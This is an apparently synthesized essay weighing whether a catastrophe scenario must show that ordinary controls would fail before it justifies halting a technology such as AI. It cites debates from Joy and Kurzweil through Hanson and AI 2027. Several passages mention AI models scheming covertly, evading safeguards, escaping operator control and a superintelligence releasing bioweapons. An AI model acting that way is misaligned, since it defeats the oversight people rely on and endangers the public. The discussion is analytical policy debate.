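# Must a catastrophe scenario show that ordinary controls would fail before it justifies halting a technology?

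## What does the argument say?

Calls to stop developing a technology often rest on a catastrophe scenario, a step-by-step account of how the technology could kill a great many people or do comparable damage. Physicists have argued over such scenarios for their experiments, and biologists for engineered microbes, but the loudest recent dispute is about artificial intelligence. Opponents of a halt often accept the scenario but argue that if someone can describe the route to disaster, someone can block it, so we can keep the technology, much as the world networked its computers and then defended them.

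Smith (2026), in *Here’s how we’re all going to die*, imagined a lone person using an AI model to start a lethal pandemic. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, replied that the direct hazard in such stories is the virus. If such a virus is feasible at all, AI may only make somebody create it sooner. Benthall therefore argued that anyone who takes the danger seriously should press for stronger public health institutions and for liability rules that deter people from making such viruses by any means. Benthall favours regulating AI, but objects that people worry about AI and overlook epidemiology. By contrast, a Current Affairs headline, *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist*, goes straight from possible catastrophe to prohibition.

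### The missing premise

Take a factory on the bank of a river. Its tanks hold a poison, a tank could split, the poison could run into the water, and a town downstream drinks from it. All of that can be true while the town still has no case for closing the factory, because the owner could fit a treatment plant that cleans whatever leaves the site. To reach closure the townspeople need one more claim. In full, their argument runs:

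1. The factory could poison the town, by a route that someone can describe.
2. No measure that costs less than closure would block the route well enough.
3. Therefore the factory should close.

Scenario writers tend to concentrate on how the catastrophe would happen. Critics instead attack the claim that ordinary controls would fail, usually by pointing out that nobody has argued for it. The townspeople's case also depends on two less obvious assumptions, that their safety is worth more than whatever the factory makes and that closing it would remove the danger. The second would be false if a rival opened the same works a mile upstream.

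A *risk pathway* is a sequence of steps by which a technology could lead to a catastrophe. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, maps such pathways for six kinds of AI risk, each running from a hazard through an event to a consequence. For weapons of mass destruction, the hazard is an AI model with the relevant knowledge, the event is the release of an agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Chin maps the steps partly to find places where somebody could intervene, so a pathway can be used both to warn of a catastrophe and to argue that it could be prevented.

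*Ordinary controls* are measures that reduce a risk while development continues, such as safety engineering, access limits, monitoring, liability, inspection and emergency response. A *halt* means stopping development of a technology, or of a defined part of it, temporarily or permanently. Slowing development is not a halt. For example, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI developers, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies improve their models more slowly so that risk prevention can keep up. He added that this does not mean halting training or technical progress.

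*Residual risk* is the risk that remains once controls are in place. Suppose the untreated factory has a one in fifty chance of poisoning the town in any given year, and the treatment plant reduces that to one in five thousand. The residual risk is then one in five thousand, and no engineer can tell the town whether to accept it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers should argue that an AI system is safe, leaves that decision to regulators, users and developers. One of its examples is a training method that OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research presented as cutting a model's scheming, meaning its covert pursuit of its own aims, from over 10% to under 1%. Someone must still decide whether to accept the scheming that remains. When the townspeople say that nothing cheaper than closure would work "well enough", they are making a claim about residual risk.

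A complete catastrophe scenario would already include the missing premise that ordinary controls would fail. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) divides the path to human extinction into stages, including the failure of intervention and the failure of recovery, and asks for a separate argument for each. Evidence that AI could do serious harm supports only one stage. By that standard, a scenario that does not address safeguards is incomplete. On the same analysis, blocking one step reduces the risk from that pathway, but other pathways may still lead to extinction. Showing that controls would block the pathway in one scenario therefore does not show that the technology is safe.

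Some people who fear AI do argue that ordinary controls would fail. Newport (2026), in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (making AI systems pursue what their developers intend) at Anthropic. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans above 10% within a decade and added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". If the figure already allows for the safeguards that developers will have by then, it estimates the risk that remains despite them, and the lack of a plan helps explain why it is so high. This is one employee's judgement in a social media post, and "not yet" allows that a plan may still be found. But it addresses whether controls would fail, which is the point the reply disputes and the bare scenario leaves out.

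AI developers treat a causal pathway to severe harm as a reason to investigate further. One company's safety framework, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines, requires such a pathway to be identifiable before the company tracks a risk. Thresholds, monitoring and safeguards come afterwards.

### Three places to close a pathway

Environmental regulators have worked with this structure for decades. Defra's *Guidelines for Environmental Risk Assessment and Management* (2011), from the British environment ministry, divide a risk into a source, a pathway and a receptor, which is something people value that the hazard could harm. In one example, benzene leaches from an underground petrol tank into groundwater and then reaches the public water supply. Harm requires all three parts, so regulators can prevent it by acting on any one of them.

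In the river example, the owner could change the source by switching to a harmless chemical or building a tank that does not split. Along the route, the treatment plant or a wall around the tank would stop the chemical. At the target, the town could put an alarm on its water intake and keep a second supply ready. British permit rules require applicants to put this kind of analysis in writing. *Risk assessments for your environmental permit* (2022) has them name the hazard, the receptor, the pathway between them, the measures they will take, and the overall risk, for which the sample answer is "low if we apply the management techniques". This is a short version of the reply, and regulators routinely work with such answers.

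Controls on AI can act at the same three places, the source, the route and the target. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, emphasizes the source most, including how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. Limits on who may use a model, and for what, act along the route. Benthall's public health institutions act at the target. Lee (2026), a cybersecurity practitioner, also focuses on the target in *Secure What Is Already Here*, which calls for returning attention to the systems people already run. Strength at the target is generally called *resilience*, the capacity of a society or system to withstand harm from any source and recover from it. Resilience therefore gives some protection against routes that nobody has thought of, unlike controls on one known route.

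Safety engineers rank some of the three places above others. NIOSH's *Hierarchy of Controls*, from the American institute for workplace safety research, puts elimination of the hazard first and protective equipment last. This ranking supports a halt only up to a point, because elimination in a workplace usually means that the firm stops using a toxic chemical and goes on making its product. Elimination amounts to a halt only when nobody can separate the danger from the technology. That may often be the case for AI. Chin counts a model's capabilities as the hazard because the biological knowledge that helps a medical researcher can also help someone building a weapon. Removing that knowledge would also remove much of the benefit.

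Timing makes the decision to halt a technology harder. According to an archived version of the *Hierarchy of Controls*, eliminating a hazard may be cheap while a process is still being designed and tends to be hard once the process is running. A halt is likewise easiest early, when people know least about whether they need one.

### How much must the advocate of a halt show?

The *inadequacy requirement* is the rule that halting a technology is justified only if someone has shown that ordinary controls are inadequate. People who invoke it can mean very different things by "inadequate".

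The most demanding reading requires proof that controls cannot work. The townspeople would have to show that no treatment plant could remove the poison, and a single working plant anywhere would disprove their claim. Few advocates of a halt try to meet that standard, and few could meet it for any technology.

On a more moderate reading, controls probably will not work well enough. This claim requires an estimate of how often they will fail and a standard for "enough." In *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, an opinion piece that *Scientific American* published before OpenAI released GPT-5, the author pressed Jan Leike, then OpenAI's head of AI safety, on whether a danger this large needs an essentially perfect solution. Leike answered that real-world solutions are never perfect, only good enough or not, and that the bar depends on how the technology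 develops. The piece concludes from the lack of any strong solution so far that the world should pause frontier development at once. That conclusion depends entirely on where the bar is set, which Leike had declined to specify.

The last reading is comparative. It says that controls would do some good, but a halt would be better overall, given the drawbacks of each. If three safer factories make the same product, the town may reasonably want this one shut even with the treatment plant running, because it would lose little by the closure. If the factory is the only source of a medicine, even a mediocre treatment plant may still be better than closure. The comparative test is therefore not simply a gentler version of the others, since it can favour a halt where controls work fairly well and reject one where they work badly.

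Much of the disagreement over AI is about how the harm from halting it compares with the harm from not halting it. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, considers the harm from regulating AI too much minuscule next to the harm from regulating it too little. She also thinks a society that stopped AI would be unlikely to stay stopped for very long, since it would hardly forget what it was missing. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* holds that nearly all future economic growth will come from AI, so pausing it would resemble pausing electricity in 1880. How likely controls must be to fail before a halt is justified depends on these harms, so two people could agree on every fact about how well controls work and still disagree about whether to halt.

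### Four meanings of "cannot work"

The phrase "controls cannot work" hides a further ambiguity, and it matters because the remedies differ.

The claim that ordinary controls would fail may mean that control is impossible in principle. Whether that is true depends heavily on the standard. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, in the *Scientific American* piece, agrees with its author that solutions to AI safety can only be probabilistic. If the standard is certainty, no control will satisfy it. A treatment plant wouldn't either, yet people live downstream of factories. The claim supports a halt only if the stakes require near certainty, which needs a separate argument.

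The claim that ordinary controls would fail may mean that they exist but fail too often. Chin draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents," which holds that small faults in a complex, tightly coupled system can combine into a disaster even when each component seems to work as intended. Adding another safeguard to such a system may not help much, since the trouble comes from the interactions, but making the system simpler might.

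A good control can also fail because nobody adopts it in time. *AI Could Break Things* gives an everyday example. Engineers have technical measures that would make phone numbers harder to fake, but institutional inertia has delayed their adoption, and fraudsters still fake numbers. Benthall's own proposal has the same weakness, because international rules against engineered viruses would need enforcement, and Benthall says that effective international law does not exist. When slow adoption is the problem, legal compulsion and more time are more natural remedies than a permanent halt. Amodei's pacing has roughly this purpose.

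The hardest case is a control that might work but that nobody can check beforehand, such as a treatment plant that only a full-scale spill could test. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a study of when and how people may shut down AI systems, describes a similar problem in which an AI system gets around a safeguard in pursuit of its own objective, and the proof that would justify stopping it may become scarcer as the stakes rise. For the worst dangers, then, requiring proof that controls have failed may mean waiting for evidence that arrives too late to use.

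### How much proof, and from whom?

Hardly anyone defends going straight from a catastrophe scenario to a halt once the argument is laid out like this. People disagree about how strong the proof about ordinary controls must be and who must supply it. The side that bears the *burden of proof* must supply the evidence, and loses if it doesn't.

The best-known text on how much proof is needed is the 1992 Rio Declaration, reproduced in the University of Copenhagen's *Precautionary principle*. Under it, governments may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage. This lowers the proof governments need before they act. However, the text refers to cost-effective measures, which will often be ordinary controls, and does not specifically authorise halting a technology.

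Industrial law is clearer about who has the burden of proof. The COMAH Competent Authority's *Guidance on the Environmental Risk Assessment Aspects of COMAH Safety Reports* (1999), which covers British sites holding dangerous substances, requires the operator to demonstrate that adequate safety measures are in place. A firm that wants a bespoke permit to discharge hazardous chemicals into surface water also carries out its own risk assessment, under *Surface water pollution risk assessment for your environmental permit* (2026). Under this approach, doubt about the factory's safety counts against its owner. The inadequacy requirement, as people usually put it to advocates of a halt, reverses this burden. The neighbours would have to show that the treatment plant would fail, and the factory would run if they could not.

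Both arrangements have defenders in AI. Sharpe, in *What if we just…didn’t build AGI?*, wants nobody to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work) until we are far more confident that it is safe, which leaves it to the builders to establish that confidence. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, faults earlier campaigners for demanding extreme actions without the evidence to justify them, and asks that rules impose the least burden necessary. By September 2026 Amodei had moved some way towards Sharpe's side, proposing that outside evaluators confirm that companies have taken enough time to make their models safe. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that safety cases and monitoring have significant costs but said pacing was worth it, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), while Mark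 Zuckerberg of Meta resisted a coordinated slowdown.

Developers who say that careful work will keep the risk down are also making a claim about controls, and it needs evidence as much as the claim that controls will fail. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. An older paper on physics experiments, *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, objects to the same habit in science, where a risk analysis can become a way to justify an experiment that everyone already means to run. When neither side can prove its claim about controls, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. The factory stays open if the neighbours bear it and shuts if the owner does.

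## Why might a route to catastrophe not justify a halt?

The best-known attempt to meet the inadequacy requirement is *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), a Wired magazine article by Bill Joy, a cofounder of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, who wanted a halt. Joy feared robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (building machines out of individual molecules) because all three could produce things that copy themselves. One such robot or microbe could become many, whereas a bomb goes off only once. Nuclear weapons had also required rare materials and closely guarded information, but Joy expected the new technologies to require little beyond knowledge, which would put mass destruction within reach of small groups. He drew one scenario from Eric Drexler, a pioneer of nanotechnology, who had described tiny replicators that could spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust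 in days. This was known in the field as the "gray goo" problem, and Joy thought a simple laboratory accident could start it.

Joy then considered alternatives to stopping. Some people had suggested leaving the planet, but Joy asked who would answer for everyone left behind. Others wanted shields. Drexler had proposed an immune system for the biosphere, made of defensive nanomachines that would attack dangerous replicators. Joy objected that nothing could prevent it from attacking the biosphere itself, as immune systems sometimes attack the body. He also quoted the writer Arthur C. Clarke, who thought that a total missile defence might be possible in a century or so but would produce even worse weapons as a by-product. Joy concluded that shields would come too late, and that developing them would be at least as dangerous as the technologies they were meant to stop. He called for *relinquishment*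 only after rejecting these alternatives. By this he meant giving up the development of a dangerous technology, which he thought would require limiting the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge.

Joy's argument therefore includes the premise that bare scenarios leave out, but he gives it little support. He offers a specific reason only for the nanotechnological shield, and says that similar difficulties apply to genetic engineering and robotics. The comparison is hard to accept for engineered viruses, since a defence such as an air filter is plainly less dangerous than the virus. Shields are also only one kind of ordinary control. Joy deals with liability in a footnote, citing David Forrest's point that if the law made developers pay for all the harm they caused, none could bear the cost of destroying the biosphere, so in theory nobody should develop nanotechnology. He says little about access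 limits or inspection, except as ways to enforce relinquishment.

Some later calls for a halt postpone a full explanation of why ordinary controls would fail. *Stop AI*, a post from the newsletter The Real AI, says that people can either stay in control of increasingly powerful AI or stop it from becoming too powerful. It finds some of the plans for staying in control acceptable but none reliable, and concludes that we should stop AI if we can. The author leaves for a future post a fuller explanation of why the other plans fail.

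John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid, who both worked with Xerox's research laboratory in Palo Alto, replied to Joy within weeks in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000). They argued that he foresaw none of the controls on the technology he described because he looked at technology alone and left out governments, courts, markets and protest movements. They recalled that futurists in the 1950s had expected a nuclear power plant in every home. Regulators, treaties, protesters and worried neighbours of Three Mile Island and Chernobyl then slowed nuclear development to a crawl. In a later version, *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), they warned that looking only at technology makes threats seem larger and solutions smaller.

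Brown and Duguid had found a real gap in Joy's essay, but nuclear power is an odd example to use in addressing it. The forces they list kept household reactors from being built rather than making them safe, and that is closer to relinquishment than to an ordinary control. They were also relaxed about robots, partly because computer science seemed no nearer to matching a five-year-old's command of language, an argument that language models have since made outdated.

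### How much to give up

Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose forecasts had first alarmed Joy, replied that October in *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000). He accepted the danger but rejected Joy's remedy. He had often defended Joy's scenarios against people who thought them technically impossible, and he expected routine biotechnology laboratories to be able to make a pathogen more destructive than an atomic bomb.

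Kurzweil argued that the benefits and dangers come from the same research, so giving up bioengineering would mean telling cancer patients that their treatments had been cancelled. In support he quoted Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who wanted to discard all technology and had written that nobody can discard the bad parts and keep the good ones. Kurzweil also saw no single nanotechnology project to shut down, because the field was the result of a long trend towards miniaturisation and many separate projects with different goals were pursuing it. He thought a broad ban would push that work underground, where terrorists and other irresponsible people would have a monopoly on the expertise.

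If Kurzweil is right that a broad halt would drive work underground, the halt would be dangerous as well as expensive. But this is a prediction, and he gives no example of a ban that had this effect. The prediction is more plausible for work that fits in a small laboratory than for work that needs a large plant.

Kurzweil still wanted to give up some technologies. He saw his disagreement with Joy as one of "granularity", meaning how broad a relinquishment should be. He favoured "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a guideline from Drexler's Foresight Institute asking nanotechnologists not to develop physical devices that can copy themselves in a natural environment. He also favoured a ban on self-copying devices that carry their own copying instructions. The nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle had designed an alternative, the "broadcast architecture", in which devices must get those instructions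 from a secure central server. A device that escaped from a factory could not then multiply unless the server allowed it.

Fine-grained relinquishment is still a halt, though a narrow one. It appeals because it removes what makes gray goo possible and leaves most of nanotechnology alone. In the river example, the town would ban one poison and keep the factory. But this works only if engineers can separate the dangerous property from the useful ones. Kurzweil admitted that the broadcast architecture is impossible in biology, where cells carry their copying instructions in their DNA. He could only suggest that nanotechnology might one day replace the DNA. For engineered pathogens, which he expected to arrive before dangerous nanomachines, he had to fall back on less tidy protections such as regulators, technological "immune" responses and police surveillance. He took some comfort from how well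 the world had coped with computer viruses.

Kurzweil's point about the underground also raises a problem for his own proposal. Anyone willing to defy a ban on nanotechnology would presumably defy a ban on certain replicators too. His best answer would be that under a narrow ban, legitimate laboratories would keep their expertise and could build defences, so outlaws would have no monopoly. That answer depends on the defences being safer than the threat. Joy had denied that they would be, and Kurzweil doesn't address this in his reply.

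### Extraordinary measures

Much the same dispute arose over AI in 2026. In 2025, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, had argued that AI is a "normal" technology like electricity, cars and the internet. Thompson (2026), a journalist, praised their essay in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, then asked what would follow if it were wrong. AI that writes code might build a better model, which would build a better one still, in a cycle called recursive self-improvement. Thompson cited the Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark, who put the chance of this happening by 2028 at 60%. Thompson observed that cars changed the world but did not transform themselves into fighter jets. He could understand a plan that treated AI as abnormal and had the government stop companies from selling products it considered too dangerous.

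Kapoor and Narayanan responded in May 2026 in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They took Thompson to support such "extraordinary" intervention, though they granted that he was vague about what it would involve, and they set out three marks by which to recognise it:

1. It is precautionary, which means that it restricts people because of harm that someone anticipates rather than harm that has already happened.
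2. It restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm. A limit on what AI companies may release, for example, falls on the makers of a tool rather than on the criminals who misuse it.
3. It bypasses the normal processes of government, for instance through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

A measure can be extraordinary without having all three marks, but the more it has, the stronger the justification it needs. Kapoor and Narayanan add that a measure is more extraordinary when a less restrictive alternative could deal with the same risk. In effect, this is an inadequacy requirement that comes in degrees. If companies selling synthetic DNA could catch nearly every order for a dangerous virus, for example, banning an AI model that knows some virology would prevent few additional attacks, and everyone who used the model for medicine would lose it. Amodei also wants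 rules to impose the least burden necessary. He argues that regulation can coerce people who doubt the risks and might turn out to be right, and that it often backfires, especially when the technology is changing quickly.

These marks fit some halts better than others. A halt that a legislature passed after open debate would lack the third. The second applies most clearly to *misuse*, meaning harm that people cause on purpose with a technology. It applies less well to *loss of control*, in which AI systems act against their operators' wishes and cannot be corrected or stopped, because the company that built the system is then much closer to being the responsible party. The case for a high bar is therefore weaker for loss of control, the danger that most worries many advocates of a halt.

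Kapoor and Narayanan also doubt that restriction would work. They call the attempt to keep dangerous AI capabilities out of the wrong hands "nonproliferation", after the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The nuclear effort took a treaty, an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and it was at least partly enforceable because nuclear weapons need enriched uranium. They see no comparable physical bottleneck for AI. The main techniques are well known, and models that anyone can download are at most a few months behind the best. To enforce nonproliferation, governments would have to license models, restrict downloads and perhaps control the movement of researchers. Even then, one breakthrough that made training cheap could undo the effort. If restrictions delay the spread of these capabilities by only a few months, Kapoor and Narayanan want governments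 to use that time to work on defences.

They add that governments have restricted technology too heavily before. The United States once limited exports of encryption software, proposed giving itself back doors into private communications, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Courts and the executive branch later rolled back these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. The episode is good evidence that officials can underestimate the harm a restriction does, but weaker evidence about technologies that might kill millions, because nobody feared that encryption would.

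Kapoor and Narayanan's alternative is resilience, and they cite computer security as the model. Someone who wants to use AI to make a bioweapon still has to get materials, use specialised equipment and acquire practical skills that are hard to learn from text. Governments can intervene at those later steps by screening orders for synthetic DNA, tracking dangerous materials and paying trusted experts to look for gaps. These measures help whether or not the attacker used AI.

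Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that governments have badly underinvested in resilience. The less restrictive alternative therefore largely doesn't exist yet. Building it takes legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, none of which the American federal government is known for doing well. Even proposals that both camps support, such as transparency and auditing, had led to no concrete federal action when they wrote. Restricting a few companies is easier, because the president can do it alone. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that policymakers who do not invest heavily in resilience may be forced into extraordinary measures that are more burdensome and less effective.

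The AI Futures Project, which wrote AI 2027, a widely read forecast of an AI takeover, rejects the premise that AI is a normal technology. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will enter a loop of recursive self-improvement within two to ten years, and that the resulting models will make any calculation about what AI cannot do irrelevant. If so, the later steps that now delay a would-be attacker may not delay an AI for long.

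### Waiting to see what goes wrong

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has a different reason for not stopping AI now. In a magazine exchange, *Debate: Artificial Intelligence Should Be Regulated* (2023), he argued that rules against failures work best when people know what the typical failures look like, and that regulators usually learn by trial and error. He thought people had hardly any idea what could go wrong with future AI. In *AI Risk Again* (2023), he compared trying to control it now to someone in 1500 trying to work out how to control the weapons and organisations of the twentieth century. He would save most of the effort to control AI until there are real systems and problems to learn from.

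On this view, the lack of proven controls is a poor argument for a halt. Controls come from experience with a technology, so they will always look inadequate beforehand, and a halt would cut off the experience that could improve them. Reason's *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research* (2023) quotes Sam Altman making a similar case for releasing weaker systems first, so that developers have more than one chance to get it right. The article also objects to the March 2023 open letter that asked AI laboratories to pause for six months. The letter said that developers should build powerful AI only once they are confident that its effects will be positive and its risks manageable, which the article takes to require nearly perfect foresight. But the letter called for confidence, not certainty, and engineers can be confident that a bridge is safe without perfect foresight.

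Hanson relies on testing, competition and liability until clearer problems appear. In his Quillette essay *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), he argues that organisations test AI systems closely because testing is cheap and because they and their customers bear most of the harm from failures. Where outsiders might suffer more, he would extend liability law and perhaps require companies to carry insurance. The point in Joy's footnote also applies here: liability is a poor deterrent to a harm too large for anyone to pay for.

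Hanson argues that harm on that scale would require a very unusual event, which he and others call "foom". A single AI system would have to go from tiny to more powerful than the rest of the world combined before anyone else copied its key innovation. It would also have to be an agent whose own goals turned against its owners without the usual tests detecting the change. Hanson considers this possible but far outside past experience, since even farming and industry benefited large parts of the world together. He thinks that without foom, an AI escaping its maker's control would be like a military coup, terrible for one country but not especially bad for the others.

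He also warns that a slowdown could become permanent. He says fear of nuclear disaster led to rules that for seventy years have kept nuclear power from achieving most of its potential. Brown and Duguid had found the same history reassuring.

The standard reply to Hanson is the Collingridge dilemma, a general form of the timing problem that halts face. David Collingridge argued in 1980 that by the time a technology's harms are clear, controlling it has become expensive and slow (Chesterman 2023). Hanson agrees that people learn about harms late, but he expects them to learn in time. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in 2019, he said that concrete signs of trouble would appear before it was too late, and his case depends on that expectation. His case for waiting also lasts only until there are real systems to study, because that is when he advises working on controls.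 In 2023 he stressed that chatbots were nothing like the agents people feared. Companies have since put AI agents on the market, so by his own reasoning much of the waiting should be over.

### One route among many

An advocate of a halt can object that these replies take the catastrophe scenario too literally. In the darker ending of AI 2027, a superintelligent AI spreads a dozen quiet biological weapons through major cities in 2030 and then triggers them with a chemical spray. Vitalik Buterin, a cofounder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, criticised that ending in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) for giving the attacker almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are.

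Buterin estimated that better air filtering and ventilation could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate detection of infections by a factor of 3, and strengthening the airways' immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together, these would reduce transmission by a factor of 18, which he considers enough to stop even measles from spreading. The figures are rough guesses, but the reasoning is sound if the measures work independently of one another. He made similar arguments about hacking and mass persuasion.

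In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2025), who co-wrote AI 2027, largely conceded that careful preparation could defeat any particular strategy, provided that a rival company with a trustworthy AI did the preparing in time. In the same discussion, Abram Demski objected that a superintelligence would probably find a better method than any that people can think of. The superintelligence might also be making the defences, and could make them badly.

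Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for stopping AI in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which includes a story about how a catastrophe could happen. On the book's website, *Why did you pick this setup?* describes the story as one of many routes to the same endpoint, so blocking it would change little.

This objection is strongest when the danger can adapt. A capable opponent, unlike poison from a factory, will look for a way around any defence. Even so, a story in which one route ends in catastrophe is not evidence that all the others do. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this, and say that their case rests on their general arguments rather than the details of the story. Some such argument is needed, because every technology could cause harm in ways that nobody has thought of, and if that possibility were enough to justify a halt, it would justify halting all of them.

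The general arguments for expecting a catastrophe are that AI is hard to align with human aims and will become powerful enough to defeat us. If both are right, defences against particular weapons will not be enough. The requirement to show that ordinary controls would fail then has to be applied to AI development itself, by asking whether developers can make AI systems trustworthy or keep them weak enough to contain. Kurzweil similarly proposed banning devices that can copy themselves in nature, instead of trying to foresee each disaster they might cause. Resilience also helps, but only against some threats. An air filter, for example, catches a virus that nobody predicted but does nothing about a cyberattack.

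### Controls that nobody adopts

Workable controls may also go unused, as when fixes for faked phone numbers were delayed. In the discussion of Buterin's essay, Yudkowsky asked why nobody had already built an AI that could talk people out of psychosis brought on by AI. He added that even after Covid-19 the world had not shut down gain-of-function research (experiments that give pathogens new abilities), let alone invested heavily in defences. Buterin admits that many of his measures would be unrealistic to deploy quickly in today's world, but he replies that AI 2027 describes a different one. He argues that if the strongest AI in that scenario can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second strongest can surely install lamps and air filters.

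This works against the scenario as written, but only if the second strongest AI is on our side. Kokotajlo replied that in the scenario nobody ever learns how to make AIs loyal, and that the leading AI could fund many impressive defensive projects while neglecting the few that might stop it. Tom Davidson, who was more hopeful, suggested asking human experts for their own list of the fifty best defensive projects and checking whether the AI had left out any good ones, though he doubted that a company would go to that much trouble.

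Halts face the same difficulty. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) points out that an effective moratorium would need every government and every firm in the computer industry to comply, and that some do not want to pause. A fair comparison would be between the controls that governments will probably adopt and the halt that they could probably achieve. It should not assume that everyone obeys the halt, or that governments run a full programme of filters, sensors and DNA screening, which no legislature has funded.

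Defences and halts also differ in what they achieve when they only partly succeed. A city that filters the air in half its buildings gets some protection, and Buterin argues that even a good chance of an attack partly failing could deter an AI from trying. If only half the world's developers halt, they may just give the lead to the other half, though the world could still gain time if those who stopped had been well ahead. Buterin would like that time because, although he argues that people could block each of the scenario's routes, he thinks superintelligent AI would be less risky in ten years than in three, and less risky again in thirty. Kokotajlo agrees that a longer wait would give people more time to develop and deploy defences.

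## What does the history of networked computers show?

Connecting computers gave attackers a new route. A thief who once had to get into a locked office to steal its files could now try to reach them from another continent, and try thousands of other computers the same night. Someone in 1980 could have described that route quite accurately and concluded that computers should stay apart. People connected them anyway and spent the next few decades defending them. Opponents of a halt infer that we should treat other dangerous technologies the same way.

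The internet's survival supports the inference only if defence kept the damage down, rather than luck or the attackers' restraint. The new technology must also resemble computer networks in whatever ways made defence possible.

Kurzweil used the computer virus as a "test case" in his reply to Joy because it copies itself, like the microbes and nanomachines that Joy feared. He recalled that when viruses first appeared, people feared that more sophisticated ones would destroy the networks they infected. He wrote that an "immune system" evolved instead and proved largely effective. He put the damage at "much less than one-tenth of 1 percent" of the benefit of computers and the links between them. In a panel discussion, *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002), he added that no one would suggest shutting down the internet because of viruses.

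Kapoor and Narayanan give a more detailed version in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay. The internet made new attacks possible, such as worms, programs that spread from computer to computer without anyone's help. Worms did billions of dollars of damage. Nobody responded by restricting access to computers. Instead, companies paid outsiders to report flaws (“bug bounties”), built safer browsers and operating systems, tested their software automatically, and got better at issuing patches to repair flaws.

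Kapoor and Narayanan also point out that software has been better than people at finding certain flaws for years. A "fuzzer" bombards a program with odd inputs to see what breaks it, and a symbolic execution engine works out which inputs would send a program down each of its possible paths. Anyone could download these tools, including criminals, but defenders had them too and knew their own systems better than an outsider could, so the tools ended up serving mainly defence. This part of the history is the most relevant to AI because a dangerous ability spread to everybody without a disaster. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the early years were painful. For a while, fifteen-year-olds could knock leading shopping sites and search engines offline, and they think government intervention might plausibly have reduced the harm.

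### Did the damage stay small?

Kurzweil gave no source for his figure, but other estimates allow a rough check. The research firm Computer Economics, as reported by the law firm Pinsent Masons, put the worldwide cost of viruses at $17.1 billion in 2000, the year Kurzweil wrote. If that were a tenth of one percent of the benefit, computers and their connections would have been worth $17.1 trillion that year, about half of world economic output. "Much less than" a tenth of one percent would require an even larger benefit. People get more from computers than they pay for, so the true benefit is larger than any sales figure, but Kurzweil's number still looks too low.

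A later, broader estimate supports the same conclusion. The White House's Council of Economic Advisers calculated that malicious cyber activity cost the American economy between $57 billion and $109 billion in 2016, or roughly 0.3% to 0.6% of national output. That total includes theft, extortion and attacks that block access to a service. All of those crimes use the connections between computers, so the total is a fairer test of the decision to connect them than of a claim about viruses.

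None of these numbers is very reliable. *The Economic Impact of Cyber-Attacks* (Cashell, Jackson and colleagues, 2004), a report for the US Congress, surveyed the estimates and found poor data, no standard way of measuring losses, and many victims unwilling to report them. More than twenty years later, Johansmeyer (2026), in *Rewriting History*, still complains of a "gaping hole" in the loss figures, and had to piece together a record of twenty-four major attacks since 1998 from whatever estimates were public.

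Kurzweil's broader point still holds, because the benefits of connecting computers outweighed the damage from viruses on any of these estimates. If viruses cost 1% of the benefit, ten times what he thought, the Computer Economics figure would imply that computers were worth $1.7 trillion in 2000. That is about 5% of world output, which is easy to believe.

But these are averages over ordinary years, and a catastrophe scenario is about the worst year. In 2004 the security researchers Nicholas Weaver and Vern Paxson modelled a worm that state-sponsored attackers build to exploit an unpublished flaw. Keizer (2004) reported for TechWeb that they thought it could easily do $50 billion of direct damage in the United States. That was around 0.4% of American output that year. The researchers called their estimates approximations at best, but a loss of this size would hurt some companies as much as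 a bad recession and would not come close to destroying the country.

### The worm of 1988

The first serious test came on the evening of 2 November 1988, when someone released a program that copied itself from machine to machine across the internet. The network then linked about 60,000 computers, mostly at universities, laboratories and government agencies, and within hours the program had reached most of the major research centres in the United States. The New York Times soon named its author as Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, and a jury convicted him in 1990.

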